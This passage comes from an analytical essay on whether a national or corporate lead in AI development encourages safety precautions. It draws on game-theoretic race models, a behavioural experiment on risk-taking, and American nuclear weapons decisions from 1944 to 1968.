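A two-month lead is dangerous in every column, which matches Aschenbrenner's view. Whether nine months is enough depends on how long full precautions take, and Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about that.

Halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. A less hostile follower takes some precautions itself, because it loses less by coming second. If the enmity is 0.5, the lead is nine months and precautions take 36 months, the follower spends nine months on safety and the leader can spend eighteen. Aschenbrenner's offer to share the benefits of superintelligence might therefore give America more time for safety, if China believed it.

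The leader in this model keeps none of its lead in reserve. When enmity is greatest, it uses its whole lead on precautions and finishes level with a follower that took none. The model assumes that winning by a day is worth as much as winning by two years, so the leader loses nothing by giving up its margin. The result depends heavily on this assumption, which other models do not make.

### More teams and better information

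In practice nobody chooses the size of the gap, so Armstrong and colleagues also draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ and calculate the average danger. They compare three cases: no team knows any capabilities, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everything. If μ is 2, so that differences in capability can matter twice as much as dropping all precautions, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

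| Race | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams usually add risk because they make the race closer. The average gap between first and second is μ/3 with two teams and μ/6 with five. But extra teams can reduce risk when teams know only their own capabilities and those capabilities vary widely. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

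Information is harmful here because teams that know they are close also know that a small cut in safety could win the race. A team that knows it is far ahead can be more careful, but on average this does not offset the added danger in close races. An accurate estimate of America's lead would therefore improve safety if the lead were long, but could reduce it if the lead were short.

A leader's safety depends on its gap to the nearest rival, even if that rival is in the same country. If an American company is a month ahead of another American company and full precautions take a year, its safety is only 0.08 at the greatest enmity. American companies may be less hostile to each other than America and China are, but even an enmity of 0.25 would raise the leader's safety only to 0.33.

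### A model in which a longer lead can discourage a pause

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable company is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk stays the same or grows as that company gets further above the threshold.

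Each company's profits rise with its own capability at rate α and fall with its rival's at a lower rate β, so a lead is worth more the longer it lasts. The companies care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the companies would find it easier to hold back if they also cared about harm to society.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a number that summarises how dangerous racing is. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race. If it is above (1 − g)α, at least one company would gain by slowing down when both are racing at full speed, and both can settle into pacing. Between those values, either racing or pacing can sustain itself. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

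When the companies pace, the one behind keeps racing until it catches up. The leader stops at some distance above the threshold, or advances with the threshold if it is already there. Once they are level, both let safety catch up and then advance no faster than it does. The leader gives up its whole lead in exchange for a lasting slowdown, which it will do only if it expects its rival to slow down too.

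Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, where both patterns are possible and the leader has a small lead. If the follower will keep racing after it catches up, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its current profits by slowing down until then, and 0.3448 by racing immediately. That difference of about 1.5 per cent is enough to make the leader race, even though both companies would be better off pacing.

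In proving their main result, Fudenberg and Koh show that a longer lead can move a company from pausing to racing, but never from racing to pausing, because a company that is further ahead gives up more by waiting for its rival. They think the same might be true of countries. If so, a government two years ahead could be less willing to stop than one nine months ahead.

The effect disappears in one important case, when the hazard is above the upper cutoff and the leader is exactly at the safety threshold. The leader then paces however large its lead is. It gains by keeping to the threshold for a while before racing on, even against a rival that never slows down. A longer lead lets it do this for longer without being caught. This is close to what Aschenbrenner has in mind, but it requires the leader to think the danger is great.

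In the model, more information can also help sustain pacing. If companies can see each other's progress only after a delay of L months, one of them can secretly race for that long and gain a lead of (1 − g)L. With g = 0.5, a six-month delay would allow a lead of as much as three months of racing. In the middle range of hazards, pacing may survive only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten it. Armstrong and colleagues find that information increases danger because the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to one another afterwards. When companies can respond, information is useful because they can threaten to race if a rival cheats.

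### How much of the hurry comes from competition?

A country might try to extend its lead by giving its companies more chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) casts doubt on whether this would make the companies safer. In its model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

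When more companies divide the same total resources, they devote a larger share to speed and the danger rises. Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect building AGI to leave them worse off. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but they raise the danger on one side of the critical size and lower it on the other. Chips that lengthen America's lead could therefore make its AI either safer or more dangerous, depending on how crowded the race is. A merger could help in some circumstances, which gives some support to Aschenbrenner's national project.

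In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure why laboratories hurry. In the model, three equally advanced laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to put into capability research. If they race, each puts in half, and they take 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their combined payoff would lengthen that period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent.

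Gan compares how much safety each month of delay must buy before a laboratory will accept it. Safety here means a reduction in cumulative hazard, where one per cent is about one percentage point of probability when the risk is small. Under the common rule, a month of delay is worth accepting if it removes 0.25 per cent. A racing laboratory demands 8.3 per cent, which has three parts:

- 0.25 per cent because it would rather have its payoff sooner;
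- 0.5 per cent because it ignores the losses that a catastrophe would cause the other two laboratories;
- 7.5 per cent because speed improves its chance of winning the commercial contest.

Ending the contest would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement that the common rule achieves. But the two competitive motives multiply each other, so this share depends on which one Gan removes first. If laboratories already took full account of the hazard from their own research, ending the contest would provide only 39 per cent of the improvement. The two shares average 65 per cent, or 44 per cent if racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75.

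These shares do not measure the motives of real companies. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the model's laboratories put half their computing power into research. Delay is so valuable in the model that impatience and the shared hazard cannot fully explain this speed, so the contest has to account for the rest. The direction of the result is more convincing than its size. The chance of catastrophe rises to 81 per cent with four laboratories instead of three, and falls to 53 per cent with two.

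One laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less than the common rule. If only one adopts the rule's slow pace, the others reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. Gan also finds that the White House Accord would not slow the race, because it leaves each laboratory's reward for speed unchanged.

Gan calculates these results for level laboratories, but the same formula can be applied when one laboratory leads. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level. Because the leader is already likely to win, another month adds less to its chance of winning. Its contest motive is about 10 per cent weaker at nine months ahead, 16 per cent weaker at one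 year and 48 per cent weaker at two.

In this model, a longer lead makes a leader more careful, but the first year of lead makes little difference. Even a laboratory two years ahead would accept each month of delay only if it cut the hazard by about 4.6 per cent, which is about 18 times the reduction that the common rule requires. A lead of a month or two over another American company would barely weaken the motive to hurry.

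### What people do when they fall behind

A leader also has to guess how a laggard will behave. Fudenberg and Koh describe Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) as being about a race to deploy a risky technology when waiting allows further learning. In such a race, a leader may have less time than its technical lead suggests. For example, a leader may have built a system that needs 12 months of testing, while a laggard is nine months from finishing its own. If the laggard also tests for 12 months, it will be ready in 21 months, after the leader. If it skips the tests, it will be ready three months before the leader, which must then leave some tests undone or let an untested system come first.

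Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) looked for this kind of gambling in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Pairs of participants played companies competing for technological supremacy. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps.

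In each round, both players got 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 points and the other got 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of stopping after each round from the fifth on. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2. If they were level, they shared the prize.

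Choosing Unsafe put the winner, but not the losers, at risk of earning nothing from the race. This risk was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. In the 90 per cent group, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time therefore had a 45 per cent chance of earning nothing.

From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that the 90 per cent group would be safer than the 60 per cent group, but found no difference. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices either.

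The opponent's previous choice mattered more. If it was Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26 per cent. A one-step lead would therefore lower a 56 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 49 per cent.

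The evidence for this last effect is fragile. The effect is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. When the analysis does not separate these situations, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play, if there is any difference. Fernández Domingos and Han found the pattern by exploring the data after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against interpreting it as causal.

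### Why the winners were less safe

Players who were behind took more risks, but winners chose Unsafe more often than losers on average. Under the rules, both players complete the same number of rounds and each Unsafe choice adds an extra half step, so an outright winner must have chosen Unsafe more often.

A five-round game shows how both findings can be true. Ana and Ben are level before rounds 1, 3 and 5, and in those rounds Ana chooses Unsafe and Ben chooses Safe. Ana is ahead before rounds 2 and 4, and in those rounds she chooses Safe and Ben chooses Unsafe. Ana wins by 6.5 steps to 6, with three Unsafe choices to Ben's two, even though she chose Safe whenever she was ahead.

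This means a national lead may make whoever holds it more careful, but less careful competitors may be more likely to get ahead in the first place. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were more likely to choose it later. A company or country that gets ahead by taking risks may keep taking them once it has a lead.

The selection is unusually strong in this experiment, because taking risks is the only way to get ahead. A real leader may be ahead because it has more chips, better researchers or an earlier start, in which case its lead is weaker evidence of its attitude to risk. Armstrong and colleagues model this difference with μ, the importance of capability compared with cutting corners.

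The experiment also provides little evidence about how people would use a long lead. A player 1.5 steps ahead could choose Safe for two rounds against an Unsafe opponent and still lead by half a step, but the researchers did not give anyone a head start. An experiment that gave large head starts to randomly chosen players would separate the effect of a lead from the effect of the habits that produce one. It could also make a setback harm both players, as an AI catastrophe would.

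### What the models leave out

In deriving the leader's choice, Armstrong and colleagues assume that the leader knows exactly how far ahead it is. A real leader might estimate its lead at nine months and worry that the estimate is three months too high. To be sure of winning, it could take only six months of precautions. If full precautions take a year and enmity is at its greatest, taking six months of precautions instead of nine raises its chance of disaster from 25 to 50 per cent. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) examines how incomplete information about capabilities affects investment in safety.

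The fixed prize is a more serious omission, and Gan's model has one too. A head start there improves the odds of winning, but does not make winning more valuable. For a country seeking military dominance, a margin of a year may be worth far more than a margin of a month. A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how much this could matter. Let full precautions take 36 months, let the follower take none, and let the leader choose how many months of its lead to spend:

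| What the leader gains from its final margin | Spent from a 9-month lead | Spent from a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 9 months | 24 months |
| Each month of margin adds 10 per cent of the basic prize | 9 months | 17 months |
| Each month of margin makes the prize 10 per cent larger, compounding | 9 months | about 10 months |

In the last row, a leader with a two-year lead is hardly more cautious than one with a nine-month lead. The leader's chance of success is proportional to the months it spends on caution, but each extra month shrinks the prize by 10 per cent. Going from 8 months to 9 raises the chance of success by an eighth, which is enough to make up for the smaller prize, but going from 11 to 12 raises it by only an eleventh, which is not enough. The leader therefore spends 10 months and keeps the other 14 in reserve.

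The compounding case may best describe an intelligence explosion, in which each month of lead represents more and more capability. But the advantage could also level off, and a leader could then use the rest of a long lead for safety with almost no loss of position.

These calculations also assume that the leader knows how dangerous its AI is. In the table, a system built without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. A leader who put the chance at 50 per cent would have much less reason to wait. The first month of precautions would raise its estimated chance of success from 50 to 51.4 per cent, a relative gain of less than 3 per cent, but would shrink a compounding prize by 9 per cent. So the leader would spend none of its lead on precautions, whether it was nine months ahead or twenty-four. With a fixed prize, it would still spend its whole lead on them, because it would have no other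 use for the time.

Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 per cent, although the surveys were not specifically about a fast takeoff. At that level of risk, a month of delay removes only about 0.3 to 0.6 per cent of hazard when laboratories are moving at racing speed. That is enough to justify slowing down under a common rule, for which the threshold is 0.25 per cent. But a laboratory deciding for itself would need a reduction of at least 0.75 per cent, even if it were certain to win, so it would not slow down however long its lead.

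## Did the United States slow down when it was ahead on nuclear weapons?

Between 1944 and 1961, American leaders had several chances to hold back on nuclear weapons while they were ahead. They slowed down only once, in 1958, when the Soviet Union stopped testing too. They had leads of up to four years, so their decisions are a test of the premise that those with enough of a lead to slow down will choose to.

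The comparison with AI is imperfect because a bomb has no aims of its own. A pause would mostly have bought time for diplomacy, not for checking whether the weapon was under control. Manhattan Project physicists did worry that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that it could not, and the check did not delay the bomb. A country leading in AI would have a more selfish reason to stop, because an unsafe system could harm its own makers first.

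### Germany drops out, 1944

Fear of a German bomb got the American project started. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and an article in The New York Review of Books explains that that discovery and evidence about heavy water gave Allied scientists good reason to think Germany was ahead. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that German research was still at an early stage. Germany surrendered the following May without having built a working reactor. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had built one in December 1942, so America was more than two years ahead. Bernstein and Cassidy describe how captured German physicists believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard the news of Hiroshima.

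The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a memoir written 40 years later, he recalls asking to leave once it was clear that the Germans had given up on building one. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons.

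Other scientists gave Rotblat their reasons for staying. Most often, they were curious to see whether the theory would work and wanted to put off any debate about using the bomb until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that the scientists who gave these reasons were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how their work was used. Security officers forbade Rotblat to discuss the real reason for leaving, so it could not start an argument at Los Alamos, the laboratory where the scientists were designing the bomb.

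No senior official seems to have proposed stopping. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West, urged Roosevelt and Churchill to take a more modest step and tell the Soviet Union about the project before they used the bomb. They refused in September 1944. That month Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the government's wartime research, warned the secretary of war that another country could catch up in three or four years.

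The war with Japan was a serious reason to continue, since American commanders expected to have to invade. But the Soviet Union was also replacing Germany as the rival to beat. Rotblat remembered General Leslie Groves, the project's director, saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though this is one person's memory of a conversation. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) finds a similar change of mood among the scientists, many of whom began to fear the post-war period as their fear of Germany faded. Beating one rival does not free a government to slow down if it then measures its lead against the next rival it fears.

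### The monopoly, 1945 to 1949

America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years and six weeks, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. Most American atomic scientists had correctly predicted that it would last four or five years, according to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) by Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore. York adds that many officials had forgotten the estimate or never heard it. They thought of the Soviet Union as technologically backward, so the test greatly surprised them.

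During those years the United States offered to give up the bomb under certain conditions. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025) recounts that in November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for a United Nations effort to eliminate atomic weapons and limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. Bernard Baruch presented the American plan in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity and send inspectors to look for hidden ones, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first and discuss controls later, and it would not give up its veto. By the end of 1946 the negotiations had effectively failed.

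The United States did not slow down while it waited for an answer to Baruch's proposal. It exploded two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, a few weeks after his speech, and kept producing more. The stockpile grew slowly at first, to about ten bombs in 1946, but production problems and demobilisation explain this better than caution does. By 1949 the stockpile was approaching 200 bombs.

Perhaps no American offer would have worked. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb program in August 1945 and was unlikely to let foreign inspectors into the country. But the Americans tried only the most demanding version. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books notes that they never seriously considered a modest deal that would have let the Soviets make some bombs while limiting numbers and uses on both sides. The failed offer also made it easier to continue the American program. The State Department's *Minutes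 of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record Bush observing at a May 1952 meeting that the Soviet rejection had strengthened public support for the program and permitted large appropriations.

Spies shortened the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the American plutonium bomb to Moscow. *The Race Accelerates* (Goncharov, 1996), a history based on Russian archives, confirms that the first Soviet bomb copied that design.

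### The hydrogen bomb decision, 1949 to 1950

President Truman announced the Soviet test on September 23, 1949. Twelve days later Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged the other commissioners to regain the lead with an intensive effort on the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. It would use an ordinary fission bomb to ignite the fusion of heavy hydrogen. More hydrogen would make a bigger explosion, limited only by the difficulty of carrying the weapon. In a report printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners said the bomb would obliterate 100 or more square miles.

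The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos during the war. On October 30 all eight members present advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. They gave a concerted program a better than even chance of producing one within five years. But six of them believed the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage, and wanted an unconditional commitment never to make it.

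The six also argued that an American program would not deter the Soviets from going ahead, and that America's large stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective for reprisals as the new weapon. Fermi and I. I. Rabi, the other two members, relied on the same stockpile but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge against the weapon. They thought it highly probable that America could detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. In terms of AI leads, the committee believed America had enough of a margin to let a rival catch up with it, or even pass it, in one kind of weapon.

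They proposed that the United States give up only one especially dangerous line of work and push ahead on the rest. The same document recommends more fissionable material, more atomic weapons for the battlefield, and continued work on the *booster*, in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient.

Three of the five commissioners sided with the committee. Truman asked three officials to advise him: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who opposed the Super. But Truman had made up his mind before they finished. McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, reconstructed the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. By his account, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told Truman that a Soviet monopoly on the weapon would be intolerable and that American restraint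 would not stop others from making it, and Truman found this persuasive by January 19.

On January 31, 1950, the three advisers met Truman for seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard the story from Acheson, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and Truman replied that in that case there was no choice. His question didn't cover how soon the Russians could do it or what America would lose by coming second. A president who asks only whether a rival can succeed will not slow down, however long the country's lead is.

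Secrecy made it harder to raise other questions. Bundy reports that George Kennan, then the State Department's head of policy planning, never knew how many atomic bombs America had. Kennan was one of the people best placed to weigh the political consequences, but he could not check the committee's argument that the stockpile was large enough. Nobody presented Truman with the Fermi–Rabi idea as a separate choice. Bundy thinks it could have become a ban on thermonuclear tests, which the two countries could have policed from outside each other's territory. There is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate.

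Bundy nevertheless concludes that Truman chose correctly on the evidence presented, and much of what historians later learned about the Soviet program supports this. *Cold War. Hydrogen Bomb*, a history of the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov's work, dates the Soviet theoretical group on the hydrogen bomb to June 1948, more than a year before the American debate. Goncharov found that a Soviet government committee took up the bomb within four days of Truman's directive, and that on February 26 the government ordered a one-megaton weapon, equal to a million tons of TNT. Truman's announcement may have hastened that order, but the work was already under way. Sakharov wrote in a memoir that Stalin's government would have seen an American halt as a trick or as stupidity, and would have carried on either way.

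So the committee was probably wrong to hope that American restraint alone would inspire Soviet restraint. Its other argument, that America could safely hold back even if the Soviets did not, is harder to dismiss.

### What restraint would have cost

| Date | Country | Device | Explosive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 1952 | United States | Mike, the first true hydrogen bomb, far too heavy to drop | 10 megatons |
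| November 1952 | United States | King, a very large fission bomb | 0.5 megatons |
| August 12, 1953 | Soviet Union | Layer Cake, partly powered by fusion | 0.4 megatons |
| March 1, 1954 | United States | Bravo, a hydrogen bomb easily adapted for aircraft | 15 megatons |
| November 22, 1955 | Soviet Union | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb | more than 1 megaton |

Strauss later argued that Truman had acted just in time, because the first Soviet thermonuclear test, the Layer Cake, came less than a year after the first American one, Mike. His argument treats the two bombs as equivalent. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) rejects that comparison, since the Layer Cake was a big boosted fission bomb and the Soviets first tested a design like Mike's three years after Mike. The American lead was nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet bomb counts as having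 caught up. Estimates of today's AI lead vary for much the same reason, because they also depend on what counts as catching up.

York used the dates of these tests to estimate what might have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviets had built a hydrogen bomb anyway. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. America would have seen the Layer Cake test in August 1953, started a crash program with better computers and several more years of theory, and tested its own hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956, somewhere from two months before the Soviets to five months after. Building a large number of weapons after a successful test usually took several years, so York thinks a gap of a few months would have made no military difference. In the meantime, America would have had King and a much larger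 stock of fission bombs.

York thinks it more probable that, without the Mike test as evidence that a much better design existed, the Soviets would have needed until 1957 or 1958 to build the weapon, and America would still have been well ahead. There was also a small chance that Eisenhower and Khrushchev would have been in power before anyone had the weapon and would have agreed not to build it.

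Goncharov's later evidence supports part of this. A month after Mike, Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb program, ordered the scientists to make every effort to complete the Layer Cake. When news of Bravo reached them in March 1954, they finally knew that an effective design for very large bombs existed. They had just abandoned one approach as hopeless and were pessimistic about another, in which a fission bomb compresses a separate fusion charge. Within about two months they had found the missing idea, which was to use radiation to compress the charge. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued that fallout from Mike might have given the Soviets the idea even earlier. Soviet designers later denied learning anything useful from the fallout. According to Goncharov, just knowing that the American bombs worked was a valuable clue.

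But York may have overestimated how long the Soviets would have needed without that clue. They had been looking for a two-stage design since before Mike. In a memo from January 1954, six weeks before Bravo, Sakharov and Yakov Zel'dovich sketched one and noted that over half the energy starts out as radiation, which put them one step from the answer. So it seems realistically possible that, as in York's worst case, America would have used up nearly all of a three-year lead and ended up about level with the Soviets. America could have survived that because it had a large fission stockpile.

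Bundy accepts York's technical case but thinks no president could have acted on it. If the Soviets had appeared to make a breakthrough after the United States chose to stay out, the political damage would have been severe, whatever the military balance. A president deciding whether to pause AI development would face the same problem, because voters can see a rival release a better system without seeing the accident that a pause prevented.

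Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb weakened once it looked feasible. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the design that made very large bombs practical. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the tone of the committee's advice would probably have been different if it had known this in 1949, because "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". The committee's moral objections applied just as well to a bomb that worked, but its members had found it easier to give up a weapon they were not sure anyone could make.

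### A proposal to postpone the test, 1952

By the spring of 1952, the Americans had a promising design and a date for the test, but no country had yet exploded a hydrogen bomb. A ban on testing could still have kept the weapon out of existence. Bush raised the idea on May 6 at a meeting of a State Department disarmament panel that also included Oppenheimer and Allen Dulles of the CIA. According to the State Department's minutes, he suggested telling the Soviets that America would not test a hydrogen bomb if they promised not to. The agreement would show whether the Soviets kept their word, without anyone having to inspect their territory.

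An official named John Ferguson objected that the United States had been insisting disarmament must begin with disclosure and verification, and a deal without inspectors would suggest that these were not essential. The Americans had adopted that principle partly to make cheating impossible, but they could have detected cheating on this deal from a distance.

Bush presented the idea only as an illustration at the meeting, but he then argued for it privately, taking it as high as Acheson. Later that year the panel recommended postponing the test. It worried that the explosion would be hard to turn back from and would help the Soviets, and it thought the next president should make the decision. Bundy, who was not a neutral historian of the panel because he had become its secretary, writes that Acheson would not change a plan with so much technical and political momentum. Nobody asked Truman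 to delay the test for the sake of an agreement. When someone suggested waiting until after the presidential election, Truman objected to letting politics affect national security, and the test, called Mike, took place three days before the vote.

With hindsight, it looks as though the United States could have delayed the Mike test without losing its lead. If it had tested Mike six months later, in May 1953, it would still have been three months ahead of the Soviet Layer Cake and two and a half years ahead of the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb. Los Alamos had already chosen November 1952 over Teller's demand for a test four to six months earlier, according to a memorandum by the physicist Hans Bethe quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

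But American officials could not know how long they had. America was fighting Chinese troops in Korea, and Fuchs had confessed to giving away secrets that included early work on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe thought the Soviets could not have developed a usable weapon directly from what Fuchs told them. Goncharov shows that Bethe was right, since the Soviet team treated Fuchs's design as a backup and never analysed it, but in 1952 this was one expert's opinion. American planners also expected to take about 18 months after a successful test to add hydrogen bombs to the stockpile. If the Soviets had used a pause to prepare in secret and then tested first, America would have waited a long time for its own weapons.

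Officials were surprised in 1949 because they had overestimated their lead, and in 1952 they were prepared for a rival much closer than the real one. The surprise probably contributed to the later fear, which suggests that an AI leader who has recently underestimated China will be reluctant to trust a reassuring estimate.

### The testing moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was suspending nuclear tests. In August, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31 if the Soviets also refrained. The Soviets tested twice more in early November, and then neither country tested again until September 1961.

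Three years earlier, Eisenhower had said that America had nothing to gain from a separate ban on thermonuclear tests. Since then, radioactive fallout had alarmed people all over the world, and experts from both sides had met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and agreed that a control system could detect most tests. America's lead also mattered. That April, the president's science advisers had concluded that stopping after the summer's tests would favour the United States, because it was ahead in warhead design and further testing would help the Soviets catch up.

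This was a very different bargain from the one Truman had considered. Both sides would stop, so America could accept the halt and keep about the same lead. The officials were less unanimous than the scientists. A working group that included people from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission could not agree on whether a halt would help or hurt America militarily, according to conclusions published by the State Department. The group expected the Soviets to improve somewhat through leaks and espionage even if nobody tested. It also warned that the effect on the weapons laboratories would depend on how long the halt lasted and whether their staff believed it was permanent.

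The halt in testing slowed weapons development less than its length suggests. The United States carried out more than 70 tests in 1958, more than in any earlier year, so its laboratories entered the pause with a lot of new data to study. They also kept designing warheads during the pause. As with Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, much of the research continued after one activity stopped.

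Advocates of small battlefield weapons pressed Eisenhower and then Kennedy to resume nuclear testing (National Security Archive, 2003). In 1961 Kennedy asked a panel of experts for advice on resuming. According to the State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, the panel was asked to assess how well America could detect Soviet tests and how each side's warheads might develop. It saw no urgent technical need to test, and Kennedy held off.

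According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Khrushchev announced at a Kremlin meeting in July 1961 that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing, and only Sakharov openly objected. He argued that new tests would yield little technically and would damage international security. The Soviets, who had evidently prepared during the halt, began on September 1 and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at around 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the Soviets began.

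The testing moratorium is the clearest case of an American leader choosing restraint, and it lasted almost three years. It also shows a weakness in agreements that freeze a lead, because the side behind has a reason to end them. The sudden Soviet test series did not overturn the military balance, since both countries already had enough weapons to destroy each other, but a country that secretly resumed work during an AI pause might gain much more. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty still allowed underground tests, so it reduced fallout more than it slowed the arms race.

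### Did the American lead produce the nonproliferation treaty?

Situational Awareness draws a more hopeful lesson from nuclear history. Aschenbrenner writes that America used its lead in nuclear technology to impose safety norms, by offering help with peaceful nuclear power in exchange for a nonproliferation regime backed by American military power. He calls this "the only path that's been shown to work" and models his proposed deal with China on it, but the dates fit his account of the nuclear case poorly.

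| Year | Step | Countries that had tested a nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan | United States |
| 1953 | Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech | United States, Soviet Union, Britain |
| 1957 | International Atomic Energy Agency founded | United States, Soviet Union, Britain |
| 1968 | Nonproliferation Treaty opens for signature | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China |

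The United States made one major offer to put atomic energy under international control while it had a nuclear monopoly, the Baruch Plan of 1946, and the Soviet Union refused it. Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology in December 1953, more than four years after the monopoly ended and four months after the Soviet Union's "Layer Cake" thermonuclear test. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, nearly 19 years after the first Soviet bomb test.

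By then the Soviet Union was helping to write the treaty. The American and Soviet delegations jointly chaired the disarmament talks in Geneva, and in August 1967 they submitted identical drafts. Moscow particularly wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany, and it became willing to agree after Washington gave up a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet partly crewed by West Germans. Both countries wanted to stop others from getting nuclear weapons, and the treaty required them to give up very little. They could keep their arsenals and had to make only a general promise to negotiate about disarmament.

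Aschenbrenner's version is partly right, because the American lead over countries with no nuclear weapons probably did help persuade many of them to sign. In 1968 the United States still had about three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and it supplied most of the reactor fuel sold outside the communist countries. Its promises to defend West Germany and Japan made it easier for them to do without nuclear weapons. But the treaty is not the precedent Aschenbrenner needs, in which a leader gets its main rival to accept limits because the rival can no longer win. It is closer to a pact between two nuclear powers to restrain everyone else, and the nearest equivalent in AI would be a joint American and Chinese policy against the spread of dangerous systems.

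The Baruch Plan is a better match for the deal Aschenbrenner has in mind, because the United States offered to share the peaceful benefits of atomic energy and asked the Soviet Union to accept controls. He could reply that Stalin refused because the Soviet Union expected to have its own bomb within a few years, whereas China could not hope to match a superintelligence. That is possible, but the offer would then have to wait until China had given up hope, and a four-year American nuclear monopoly did not make Stalin give up.

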